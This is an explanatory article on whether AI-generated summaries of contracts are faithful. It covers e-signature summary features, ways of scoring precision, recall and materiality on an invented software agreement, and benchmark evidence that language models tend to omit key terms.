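# Faithfulness of AI-generated summaries of contracts and legal documents

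## How AI summaries came between contracts and the people who sign them

Signing a contract normally binds the signer to all of its terms, including any the signer never read. An AI summary of a contract is a short account of those terms, generated from the full document by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies that draft and send contracts had these summaries first. In 2025 and 2026, makers of electronic-signature software also added them to the screen where a tenant or a new employee signs. Someone who decides to sign based on a summary still agrees to the full contract, which is a different and much longer text.

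### How a language model summarizes a contract

The software first converts the contract to plain text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds an instruction, for instance to list the key terms in plain English. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next, given the contract, the instruction and the summary so far. The software picks a likely token, appends it and runs the calculation again until an end marker comes up. If x stands for the contract and instruction together, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is:

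P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This calculation has no step that compares a finished sentence with the clause it describes, so a summary is accurate to the extent that training has made accurate continuations more probable than inaccurate ones. Many current models generate reasoning first, in which they can go back over a clause, but they produce that reasoning through the same token-by-token process. A developer who wants a separate check therefore has to build one.

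When a contract is very long, or a question covers a whole archive of contracts, the software often first searches for the passages that look most relevant and gives the model only those. If the search misses a clause, that clause cannot affect the answer, however good the model is.

Products that summarize contracts usually combine extraction and rewriting. Extraction finds a passage and copies it, or puts its content into a field such as "monthly rent". Rewriting produces new sentences. Suppose a clause says, "The customer may terminate on ninety days' notice, except during the first two years." Extraction copies the sentence, and anyone can compare the copy with the original. A rewrite might say, "You can cancel with 90 days' notice", which is easier to read but wrong for the first two years.

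Allan Thygesen, the chief executive of the signature company Docusign, said in The Verge's interview *Docusign’s CEO on the dangers of trusting AI to read, and write* that the risk of hallucination (a statement with no basis in the source text) is far lower for extraction than for drafting. He gave no figures for the comparison, and a plain-English summary lies somewhere between the two tasks. Docusign first developed its extraction tools on public agreements, where human raters found a very good level of accuracy, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on companies' private agreements. Thygesen said the company had since regained most of the lost accuracy with the help of 150 million private agreements whose owners had consented. The drop is a reason for caution about any accuracy figure based only on public contracts, which are the easiest for outside researchers to get.

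### The parts of a contract that cause trouble

A contract is harder to condense than a news story of the same length because its clauses change one another's meaning. Five kinds of provision matter most here:

- Definitions give a word a special meaning throughout the document, often a narrower or wider one than it has in ordinary speech. Drafters usually mark such words with capital letters.
- Cross-references make one clause depend on another, with phrases such as "subject to clause 14".
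- Carve-outs are exceptions that take certain cases out of a general rule. They may sit in the same sentence as the rule or many pages away.
- Liability caps limit how much one party can recover from the other when something goes wrong, commonly to a fixed sum or to the fees for some period.
- Renewal clauses settle what happens when the term ends. Under an automatic renewal, the contract runs on for a further term unless one party gives notice by a deadline.

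Suppose a shop pays a payroll bureau $12,000 a year, and the bureau leaks employees' bank details, which costs the shop $200,000. One clause caps the bureau's liability at a year's fees, but the cap is "subject to clause 14", which lifts the cap for breaches of confidentiality. The contract's definitions exclude employee data from "Confidential Information", so the cap still applies and the shop can recover only $12,000. A summary that reports only the cap gives the right figure by luck, because if the definition had included employee data, that figure would be $188,000 too low.

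### Summaries on the signing screen

Docusign offered summaries to signers before its publicized launch of the feature. Docusign's *Using Generative AI for Contracts and Agreements* describes an earlier version, Agreement Summarization, which used OpenAI's models and was released to a small set of customers. By mid-2025 some signers saw the summaries often enough to complain. In *How To Disable AI Summary?*, a thread on the company's user forum, bdwilliams (2025) asked how to stop the prompt from appearing at every signing. That August Docusign (2025) added question answering for signers, starting with its real estate plans.

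The general launch came on January 13, 2026, when Docusign (2026) announced plain-English summaries and question answering for signers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. A company blog post describes wider availability, for all English-language documents worldwide. Thygesen told The Verge that Docusign had held back the consumer version for a long time to reach a high level of accuracy.

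The signer can request an overview of the agreement and type questions, such as what happens on cancellation. Fast Company's *Docusign's AI will now help you understand what you're signing* describes a demonstration in which the software summarized a residential lease, listing the rental period, the monthly rent and which utilities the landlord and the tenant each had to cover. The software also answered a question about pet fees and linked to the relevant passage, highlighted in the lease, so the reader could go from the rewritten answer to the contract's own words.

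In the 2025 forum thread, a Docusign moderator explained that the sender or the sender's account administrator can turn the summary off if their subscription allows it. Signers can only choose not to click on it. This seems not to have changed since the launch, because *Trainer Tip* (Rodrigues, 2026), a post by a Docusign employee, still treats the feature as something that senders and their administrators enable. On another Docusign forum page, a sender objected that signers should read the document itself, or at least have no AI summary to use as an excuse. A moderator replied that the summary helps signers get oriented but does not replace reading the whole agreement.

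Adobe Acrobat Sign, a competing service, has a similar feature for eligible business accounts in North America and Europe. According to Adobe's guide for administrators, the feature is on by default once the organization accepts Adobe's generative AI terms. The administrator decides whether senders may share summaries with recipients, and if so, the sender decides whether to share one for each agreement.

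Adobe's instructions conflict on whether senders can review the summary before sending an agreement. Its guide for senders says they cannot, because Acrobat Sign generates the summary only after the agreement is sent. The administrators' guide describes the same order of events, but its best practices include telling senders to "review and edit" summaries before sending. A sender who later finds a mistake can withdraw recipients' access, but only until the first recipient has finished. A recipient who acts quickly could read a faulty summary and sign before the sender has looked at it.

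A third service, DottedSign, offers signers a one-click summary in a test version, provided that sender and signer both have paid plans.

The vendors warn that summaries can be wrong, but the clearest warnings are in places where few signers would look. Adobe cautions in both guides, which are help pages for senders and administrators, that a summary may be incomplete or inaccurate and that the full agreement remains authoritative. Neither guide describes the warning, if any, that a recipient sees while signing. In the blog post that introduced the January features to signers, Docusign promises clarity and confidence but does not caution readers about accuracy. Thygesen mentioned disclaimers in the product but did not quote them.

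Docusign (2025) is blunter in the legal terms for its AI services, which give no warranty for the output, state that it may be incorrect, and make the customer responsible for reviewing it, including by human review. In an ordinary signing, the paying customer is the business that sent the document. If the summary appears only when the signer clicks for it, as the moderator described, it is hard to see how that business could review the exact text the signer reads.

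### What Docusign's survey found

To support its launch, Docusign surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling service OnePulse in December 2025. The company describes the respondents as people who regularly review or sign contracts. Nearly 60% said they had agreed to terms they did not fully understand, and nearly 75% said a plain-English AI summary would make them more confident. Complex contracts left 29% frustrated and 19% anxious about missing details.

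This is a vendor's survey in support of a product, and the announcement doesn't give the question wording or sampling method. The 60% figure is believable, if only because people have little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing habit. The blog post's claim that only 2% of signers skip or skim agreements is much harder to accept. That figure is presumably self-reported, and Docusign's chief executive, Thygesen, gave a different picture within days of the launch. He told The Verge that people with a sensitive contract ought to see a lawyer, but "they just sign".

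The 75% figure measures how confident people expect to feel, not whether they would understand the contract better. An inaccurate summary could raise confidence as much as an accurate one. Docusign had promised to eliminate "signer hesitation", which suits a company whose customers want completed signatures. In Windows Central's *Would you trust AI to read a contract before you signed?*, the journalist Sean Endicott wondered whether hesitation before signing is a bad thing. Endicott also expected people to use the summaries instead of reading the contracts, much as they put cotton swabs in their ears despite the advice on the box.

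### When an AI agent has done the negotiating

In the cases so far, the signer has the contract on the same screen as the summary. Signers are further removed from the contract when software has also negotiated it. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, in dealings with third parties. The principal can authorize a deal in advance or, if the agent exceeds that authority, approve it afterwards. This later approval is called ratification, and it binds the principal to the deal if certain conditions are met, mainly concerning what the principal knew. Here, an "AI agent" is a program that negotiates for a person or organization, whether or not it counts as an agent in law, and the "principal" is whoever it negotiates for.

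Such programs already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, while companies work out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Docusign (2026) announced in September that it would let every AI agent connect to its service from the end of that month. The company had been more tentative about automated bargaining in July, when an interview with its chief legal officer, Artificial Lawyer's *Docusign’s Legal Tech Strategy With Jim Shaughnessy* (2026), treated it as a future possibility.

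The closest thing to approval by summary comes from Lio, a start-up that sells AI purchasing agents. In a podcast covered by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, its chief executive, Vladimir Keil, said that no customer trusts a fully autonomous negotiator on the first day. In each round, the agent drafts a proposal and a person confirms it before the agent acts. As trust grows, customers let the agent negotiate alone on larger purchases, from thousands of dollars up to hundreds of thousands. Human specialists stay involved throughout in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. A person therefore approves the agent's terms round by round, before anything binds the customer, but this does not establish that people approve finished contracts after reading only a summary.

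It is reasonable to expect that people will rely on summaries when they approve contracts negotiated by AI agents, but this is still a prediction. Signers already see summaries when they decide whether to sign, and some people make their own. The Verge's interviewer mentioned a colleague who pastes agreements into ChatGPT. Thygesen expects companies to keep humans at key decision points for a very long time, so someone will have to approve the agents' work. Reading each contract in full would use up much of the labor the agents were supposed to save. The pressure to rely on summaries should be strongest for small deals. Keil said that before agents, companies did not negotiate purchases under $50,000 because they lacked the staff, and such companies are unlikely to find someone to read those contracts closely.

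Some principals may skip the later approval. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that companies using Amazon's software marketplace can give a buying agent a budget and a set of rules in advance. A purchase within those limits needs no further consent, so the company would read any summary only after the agent had bought the software. Such limits work well for price, which is easy to cap, but less well for an unusual carve-out or renewal clause, because somebody has to anticipate the problem to write a rule against it.

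## What makes a summary of a contract faithful

Someone who approves a contract after reading only a summary needs that summary to be faithful, which requires three things. The contract must support every statement in the summary. The summary must include every material term, meaning any term that could change whether a reasonable person in the reader's position accepts the deal. It must also leave a true overall impression, which depends on how its statements combine as well as on whether each is correct. A summary can easily meet the first requirement and fail the other two.

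Article 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014) requires the short document that summarizes certain investment products for ordinary buyers to be "accurate, fair, clear and not misleading". The document must also provide key information and agree with any binding contractual documents, according to the text on Better Regulation, a legal database.

Researchers who test AI summaries often mean something narrower by "faithful". Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as the degree to which an output is accurate, reliable and aligned with its source or with a known correct answer. In practice, researchers often check each sentence on its own. Under the grading instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence passes only if the source directly supports or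 trivially implies every factual claim in it. The instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) are more lenient and allow a sentence to omit details or use broader terms as long as it keeps the original information. An annotator who followed them loosely might accept "you can leave if the price rises" for a contract that allows this only after a rise of more than 5%.

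Neither set of instructions penalizes a summary for leaving out a term. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an automatic grader for clinical notes that was originally instructed not to flag omissions. A high faithfulness score may therefore show only that the source supports the statements in the summary.

### The sample agreement

An invented contract makes the differences easier to see. A company subscribes to business software on these ten terms:

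1. The agreement runs for 24 months.
2. The customer pays $4,000 a month.
3. The agreement then renews automatically for 12 months.
4. To stop the renewal, the customer must give 90 days' notice.
5. The supplier may raise the price on 30 days' notice.
6. The customer may leave if a price rise exceeds 5%.
7. The supplier's liability has a cap, equal to the last 12 months' fees.
8. The cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality.
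9. Disputes go to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case.
10. The supplier may reuse the customer's data after removing details that identify people.

Another summary might read, "The agreement runs for 24 months at $4,000 a month. You may leave if the price rises by more than 5%. There is no cap on the supplier's liability for breaches of confidentiality." The contract supports every statement, but the summary omits six terms, and the customer will probably expect the deal to end after two years at a cost of about $96,000. The last sentence also makes the supplier look generous, although the supplier owes at most a year's fees for most other failures.

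The missing terms can mislead a reader in two ways, which a securities case helps to separate. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification, from pure omissions, where a speaker says nothing. It held that the antifraud rule in question covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In the example, mentioning the uncapped liability without the general cap is a half-truth. Leaving out data reuse is closer to a pure omission, because no other sentence mentions data.

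A pure omission can be just as harmful to someone about to sign. A signer who asks for the key terms will assume that anything the summary leaves out is not key, an assumption readers might not make in other settings.

Consumer protection also has a precedent for requiring a true impression. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (1983), judges an advertisement by "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". In its view, accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) reports a similar effect in news previews, which can seem factual but mislead by omitting critical conditions.

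### Scoring a summary

Suppose an AI summary of the sample agreement reports terms 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 correctly. It also tells the customer that they may leave after any price rise, which distorts term 6, and it omits terms 4, 8 and 10. The usual way to score it combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the summary's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the required points that it correctly reports:

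Precision = 6/7 ≈ 0.86

Recall = 6/10 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 12/17 ≈ 0.71

F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays closer to the lower of the two, so a summary cannot get a high score by making just a few safe statements. The three-sentence summary above has perfect precision, but its recall is 4/10, so its F1 is about 0.57.

Someone has to decide which points a summary must include. One method that Malin and colleagues describe extracts facts from both the source and the summary and compares the two sets. But if every fact in a long contract counts, no short summary can have good recall. The alternative is to use a checklist of required points. For *ExpertLongBench* (2025), researchers worked with legal researchers for roughly 11 hours to settle on 26 items that a summary of a court case should cover, such as the type of counsel. The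 people who write such a checklist decide in advance what is material, so the usefulness of the recall figure depends on how well they choose the items.

The score also depends on how the list divides the contract. Terms 7 and 8 are a rule and its carve-out. If the list treated them as a single item, the summary's bare statement of the cap would count as a distortion instead of a correct report. For the same summary, precision would fall to 5/7, recall to 5/9 and F1 to about 0.63.

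A bigger weakness is that the score counts every term equally. If the summary had included the 90-day deadline and left out arbitration instead, it would still score 0.71. Yet a customer who no longer needs the software and doesn't know about the deadline will pay for another year, which costs 12 × $4,000 = $48,000 even without a price rise.

The distorted term could also be expensive, although it counts as only one mistake in seven when precision is calculated. Suppose the supplier raises the price by 4% after six months, to $4,160 a month, and the customer relies on the summary and leaves. The supplier could then claim $74,880 in fees for the remaining 18 months.

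One remedy is to weight recall by what is at stake. Let w be the weight of a term, and let r be 1 if the summary reports the term correctly and 0 if it does not. Then:

Weighted recall = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₀r₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)

The weights below are invented. Two customers each divide 100 points among the terms, based on how much it would hurt them to sign without knowing each one. One customer needs the software for a single two-year project, and the other expects to keep it for many years.

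| Term | In the summary | Weight for the two-year project | Weight for the long-term user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Length | Correct | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Price | Correct | 15 | 30 |
| 3. Automatic renewal | Correct | 10 | 5 |
| 4. Notice to stop renewal | Missing | 35 | 5 |
| 5. Price rises | Correct | 5 | 20 |
| 6. Right to leave | Distorted | 5 | 10 |
| 7. Liability cap | Correct | 5 | 5 |
| 8. Exception to the cap | Missing | 5 | 5 |
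| 9. Arbitration | Correct | 5 | 5 |
| 10. Data reuse | Missing | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted recall | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The same summary is much worse for the first customer than for the second, and the unweighted score of 0.60 does not show how good it is for either. The choice of weights largely determines the score, so an evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any summaries and publish them with the result.

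### Ken Adams's objection

In *Something Else to Not Use AI For* (2024), a post on the blog of the contract-technology company LegalSifter, the contract-drafting writer Ken Adams argues that nobody should summarize contracts. First, everything in a contract matters, much as in software code, where leaving something out can have bad results. Second, a summarizer usually has to change some words as well as cut others, and a different word in a contract can have a different legal effect.

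Adams tested this on one long sentence, containing six promises, from a consultant's contract. ChatGPT 4 did much better than ChatGPT 3.5 but still changed the content. The consultant had promised work that would "materially conform" to the specifications for a year, which leaves room for trivial defects. In the summary, the work simply had to meet the agreed requirements. The summary also replaced "pending or threatened litigation" with "legal issues" and three defined terms with "work". When Adams submitted the whole contract, the summary was too thin to be useful, though Adams assumed one could ask for more detail.

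Those models are long out of date, and the test covered only one sentence. But the two reasons are about contracts, so they apply to better models too. Adams thinks it is reckless to rely on anything but the contract itself to understand its implications, whoever wrote the summary.

Adams instead recommends an outline, which describes how the contract is organized, points out the key elements and issues, and leaves the reader to look up the details. An entry can be as basic as the governing law, or it can include a warning. Adams's outline of the consultant's sentence goes clause by clause and notes which promises are obligations and which are statements of fact. For the sample agreement, an entry might read, "Renewal (terms 3 and 4): automatic unless the customer gives notice in time." Even without the number of days, the customer would learn that there is a deadline and where to find it.

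An outline also omits and rewords. The consultant had promised to "use industry best practices" to keep out harmful code. In Adams's outline, the consultant "must protect against harmful code", which sounds like a stricter duty. ChatGPT 4 had kept the reference to best practices, so its summary of this clause was closer to the contract than the expert's outline. Such changes are acceptable in an outline because readers are expected to go back to the contract, but someone who signs without opening the contract is relying on the outline as a rather vague summary.

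### Materiality depends on the reader

The best reply to Adams is that many clauses would not change a particular reader's decision, even if every clause may matter to someone. A clause that lets the parties sign separate copies, for example, is unlikely to put anyone off the software. The FTC similarly treats information as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct. When a company aims its claims at a specific group, such as terminally ill people, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

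Contract law also considers individual circumstances. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Materiality* (2016) gives the example of a seller who honestly but wrongly says a house was built in 1922 instead of 1923. The mistake is not material unless the seller knows that the buyer has a sentimental or other reason to want a house from 1922. By analogy, a summarizing tool need not account for every personal circumstance a signer hasn't mentioned. But if the customer has typed that the project ends after two years, the tool has enough information to put the notice deadline near the top.

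Lawyers seem able to rank clauses by importance for a particular reader, though not very precisely. For *What to Read in a Contract?*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) hired three lawyers to compare 3,300 sentences from 11 leases. The lawyers saw four sentences at a time and picked the most and least important for either the tenant or the landlord. The researchers turned these choices into a full ranking. Entitlements ranked above prohibitions in 39% of comparisons between the two for tenants and 56% for landlords. A single summary of a lease would therefore suit one side better than the other.

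The researchers split the lawyers' judgments in half to test how consistent the rankings were. The rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical order. An earlier trial asked for importance scores from 0 to 5, and agreement was poor. This suggests that lawyers find it easier to agree on which of two clauses matters more than on which clauses are material, but writing a short summary requires deciding which are material. The leases came from companies' filings with the US securities regulator, so an ordinary home tenant might have different priorities.

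### A clause for a rare event

Adams's position looks strongest for clauses that almost never apply but matter a great deal when they do. Term 8 of the sample agreement, which lifts the cap for breaches of confidentiality, matters only if the supplier leaks something. A summarizer that kept only what customers commonly need would omit it.

Sancheti and colleagues did not define importance for their lawyers, but the lawyers later explained some of their reasoning. They considered the size of a liability and ranked blanket promises to cover another party's losses above the cost of alterations to the property. They also gave more weight to liabilities that were more likely to arise.

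In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on the same two factors, its probability and its magnitude. A company had publicly denied that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold after the denial sued. The court refused to treat all talks as immaterial until the parties had agreed on price and structure, because any such fixed test would include too much or too little. A fixed checklist for contract summaries is open to the same criticism.

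Suppose a medical clinic keeps patient records in the software, and a leak would cost it $500,000. Under the cap it could recover $48,000, so term 8 is worth up to another $452,000. If the chance of a leak during the contract is 2%, the expected value of the term is $9,040. A 20% chance of missing the deadline and paying for an unwanted year has an expected cost of $9,600. Although a leak is unlikely, term 8 matters about as much as the deadline, so a summary for the clinic should include both. For a warehouse whose worst leak would cost $30,000, term 8 changes nothing, since that loss is below the cap.

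Multiplying probability by loss can understate a term's importance. If an unrecovered loss of $452,000 would bankrupt the clinic, term 8 matters more than its expected loss of $9,040 suggests. The calculation also doesn't show which party a term favors. Term 8 favors the customer, so leaving it out makes the contract look worse than it is. The clinic might turn down a deal it would have accepted, or sign and then, after a leak, settle for $48,000.

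The test partly answers Adams, because it gives a reason to keep one rare-event clause and drop another. But it requires facts about the reader that the contract does not contain, such as what data the customer will store. Adams similarly says that outlines have to fit a given need, and doubts that ChatGPT could gather the necessary information. A tool that doesn't ask about the reader has to assume the reader is a typical customer or include more clauses to be safe, which reduces the time the summary saves.

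### True statements that are not in the contract

Legal experts often deliberately break the rule that the source has to support every statement in a summary. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, studied experts' summaries of 1,504 European Union legal acts and of several thousand French legal and regulatory documents. They used software to extract the laws, organizations, places and people named in each summary, and checked whether the document named them too. They reported that 66% of the names in the European summaries and 68% in the French ones did not appear in the documents, although the counts in their table give about 62% for the European set. Some of these names may appear in the documents in a different form.

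Experts may include useful information in a summary that is missing from the original text. For example, the summary of a March 2019 EU regulation on the documents that companies publish when they offer securities lists a 2020 regulation that amended it. The original text predates the amendment, so someone who read only that text might follow outdated rules.

Bendahman and colleagues call such an addition an "abstraction" when an expert makes it and a "factual hallucination" when a model does. They then trained a model to make more of these additions by giving it names from related documents. On the European acts, the model went from reproducing 19% of the experts' additions to reproducing 30%, counting only additions that appeared elsewhere in the collection. But the model also made errors, and in one summary it cited Regulation 2017/1939 instead of 2017/1938. No legal experts evaluated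 the output, and the documents were laws and official texts, not contracts.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) separated false additions in summaries from those that are true but cannot be inferred from the source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) built this distinction into its labels for summaries by ten models of the time. An "unwanted" hallucination either contradicts the source or is neither supported by it nor true. A "benign" one lacks support in the source, but common sense, reasoning or general knowledge backs it up, and a reader would accept or even welcome it. "Questionable" covers cases where people would disagree on the label.

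The annotators agreed fairly well on which summaries were consistent and which were unwanted, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the benign and questionable labels was low, even though most of them were specialists. The source passages were short, mostly between 106 and 380 words, and the researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases.

The benign label is risky for contracts because a contract term usually creates an obligation instead of describing the world, so general knowledge cannot correct it. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful. But if a contract requires 90 days' notice and the summary gives a more familiar 30, the summary is wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies this kind of error by testing whether models report what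 a document claims or override it with their own knowledge.

Statements about the surrounding law can be true and useful without being in the contract. A consumer might have a statutory right to cancel within 14 days that the contract never mentions. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of AI tools for legal research, counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it falsely claims that a source supports it. "Under this agreement, you can cancel within 14 days" fails that test even if the consumer has the right, and it could send them looking for a clause that does not exist. A summary can instead give this information in a separate note that names the statute, so that the reader knows the right does not come from the contract and can check whether the statute applies to them.

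## Terms that summaries leave out

The clearest evidence that AI summaries of legal documents leave out more than they get wrong comes from court records. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 US civil rights cases and compared the results with summaries by legal experts. Most of the models had higher precision than recall.

### Court cases summarized by 12 models

The cases came from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website whose experts spend one to four hours on each summary. Plaintiffs filed 83 of the 100 cases in 2025, so those cases were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each case consisted of court documents totaling about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models also received definitions of the 26 checklist items from *ExpertLongBench*, such as the filing date, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement. The prompt's instructions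 were to write a narrative that was not "excessively long or overly detailed".

Another model scored each summary by extracting the values for each item from the summary and from the expert's version, then matching the two lists. The best summarizer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a precision of 66.6, a recall of 55.3 and an F1 of 59.1, all out of 100. The researchers report that precision was at least 10 points above recall for ten of the 12 models, although their table shows a gap of 9.8 for one of the ten, Claude Opus 4.1. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had slightly higher recall than precision.

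A true fact that the expert left out counts against the model's precision, so a precision of 66.6 does not mean that a third of the statements were false. Recall is similarly limited because it measures agreement with one expert's selection. The scoring is also noisy. The best open model at extracting checklist items scored 69.2 against human annotations, and the annotators scored only 83.6 against one another. Even a complete summary in different words would probably score well below 100, so the comparisons between items and between case lengths are more informative than the totals.

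On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements. The other leading models also did worst on settlements, related cases and court-appointed monitoring. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so the exact settlement scores mean little. Still, a settlement is the part of a court record most like a contract, because it is an agreement between the parties.

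Summaries of longer cases generally left out more. Between the shortest and longest groups of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell from 63.6 to 47.9, while its precision rose from 63.4 to 68.1. Its summaries grew only from 405 to 560 words on average, while the experts' grew from 470 to 1,339. GPT-5's F1 rose slightly over the same range, but its recall also fell, from 62.6 to 50.7. Some of the other models could not fit the longest cases in their input, so the researchers cut text from the end of each document. This may have removed some items before those models started summarizing.

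The researchers found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that none of the checklist's 26 items covered, with an average of 6.8 such facts per summary. GPT-4.1 reproduced these facts best but scored only 17.3 out of 100. On the *Gavel* project website, Dou and Xu add that many models leave out the names of people and organizations.

### Extracting one item at a time

Much of the missing information was in the case documents, and a model could extract it. In another experiment, Dou and colleagues split the documents into 16,000-token pieces and had a model read them in order, updating its list of checklist values after each piece. Recall was 28.2 points higher on average than in the summaries by the five leading models, a relative gain of 60%. The gain was 36.6 points for settlements and 45.9 for related cases, but only 13.9 for basic facts such as the filing date.

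This method also added many unwanted values, because a wrong value from one piece tended to stay on the list. In a set of 40 cases, the small open model Qwen3 30B-A3B, reading piece by piece, left out only 15 of the 651 items that the experts had reported, but it supplied a value for 188 of the 389 items that the experts' summaries did not contain. GPT-4.1, which read each case whole and answered a separate query for each item, left out 49 and supplied 107 extra values. Some of the extra values may be correct but were considered unimportant by the expert.

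The researchers also built an extraction agent, GAVEL-Agent, to find the items without reading everything. It gives a model six tools to list the documents, read up to 10,000 tokens of a document, search for a text pattern, and view, add to or replace checklist entries. Every entry must include a quotation and its location. The best version ran on Qwen3 30B-A3B and used 26 agents, one for each item. It scored 43.5 and used 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1, which scored 46.9 when given whole cases. A single agent handling all 26 items did poorly.

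The agent had higher precision but lower recall than the other two methods, so it reduces cost more than it reduces omissions. Asking directly about settlement terms did not solve the problem either. Expert summaries reported these terms in 12 of the 40 cases, but GPT-4.1 found none in five of those 12, and the agent found none in seven.

### Finding a clause and choosing to report it

Models appear to do much better on contracts when they answer one question at a time. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models the full text of 102 commercial contracts and asked about 41 types of clause. The models had to copy the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". When the contract did have a relevant clause, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly replied that there was none 1.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.1% for GPT-4.1 and 30.6% for a compressed version of the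 small open model Qwen3 8B.

Together with GAVEL, these rates suggest that a strong model can find a clause when asked and still leave it out of a summary. If so, a signer whose summary omits the renewal clause could still learn of it by asking, but only someone who already suspects a problem will think to ask.

The rate of false denials is a lenient measure, however, because a model passes by copying any text at all. The small model Gemma 3 4B had a perfect rate of 0.000 and an F1 of only 0.188. A stricter test is whether the model returned the whole of the passage that human annotators had marked. Liu and colleagues did not list recall on this basis, but they did publish F1 and F2, a similar score that gives more weight to recall. The two together determine it:

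Recall = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this gives 3 / (5/0.604 − 2/0.497) ≈ 0.71. The table compares the three large models included in both studies.

| Model | Wrongly denied that a clause existed (Liu and colleagues) | Returned the whole clause (calculated from their scores) | Recall in case summaries (Dou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 71% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 62% | 53.5% |
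| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 69% | 49.4% |

On the stricter measure, the gap between finding and reporting shrinks from more than 40 percentage points to between 8 and 20. Judging by the same published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro copied out some text for roughly half of the questions where the contract didn't contain the clause in question. Its rate of false denials is therefore low partly because it answers "no" less often than it should.

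The studies also differ in ways that make it unreliable to subtract one result from the other. One used single contracts, the longest about 300,000 characters, and the other used bundles of court documents that could be several times longer. Answering a question about one clause is easier than writing a narrative that covers 26 items, some with many values. The contracts come from a dataset published in 2021, so the models may have been trained on them. One difference works in the opposite direction, because the summarizing models were given the checklist, and a signer who just asks for a summary doesn't provide one.

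The piece-by-piece experiment better supports the inference because it recovered missing items from the same kind of records, without switching to contracts. The inference is probably right for common clauses but doubtful for unusual ones, which models may fail to find at all. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 near zero for clauses that leave liability uncapped and for the notice needed to stop a renewal (terms 8 and 4 of the sample agreement). A proper test would give one model the same contracts for both tasks, but nobody appears to have published one.

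### Newer models and actual contracts

There also appears to be no published measurement of what 2026 models omit from contract summaries. Common tests of contract understanding cannot measure this. In one that *Thomson* (2026) describes, the model identifies whether a single clause is of a given type, so it never has to decide what to include.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from extraction rather than summarization. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked models for 26 fields from each of 24 contracts, all in one request. Lawyers had marked the correct answers. Recall was 0.86 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.90 for GPT-5.4, and all three had lower precision than recall. GAVEL usually found the reverse, perhaps because models tend to fill in every field of a form but leave things out of a short narrative.

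These models still missed between 10% and 14% of the marked answers, even though the request named every field. The researchers work for Onit, whose own extraction model came first in the comparison. They also used only contracts in which an earlier pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so the test is weak evidence of how the models handle contracts with unusual contents.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tests more directly which points a model reports. Its contract test gives the model a scenario and one clause from a Japanese contract, and asks for the risks to the client, points to negotiate and a revised clause. Answers are scored against a checklist of three to six points from an official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.8% of the points. The length of the document can't explain the omissions, because the model had only one clause to read. Opus 5.5 also did the grading, and some of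 its other points may have been good ones that the commentary doesn't mention. Still, the result suggests that a much newer model can differ widely from experts about what deserves mention.

A summary with such gaps can still look right. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) describes a summary of a Korean court opinion on a contract that was void because the plaintiff lacked the capacity to make decisions. The summary reported that result correctly but left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's answer to it. The small model Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary, but the expert annotation marked the missing material as legally essential.

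### Limited space

A short summary has to omit something. If it has room for B words and each term takes about c words to report, a contract with n material terms sets a ceiling on recall:

Recall ≤ B / (c × n)

The sample agreement has ten terms. If each takes 15 words to state, a 90-word summary can include at most six of them (90/150 = 0.60), however good the model is.

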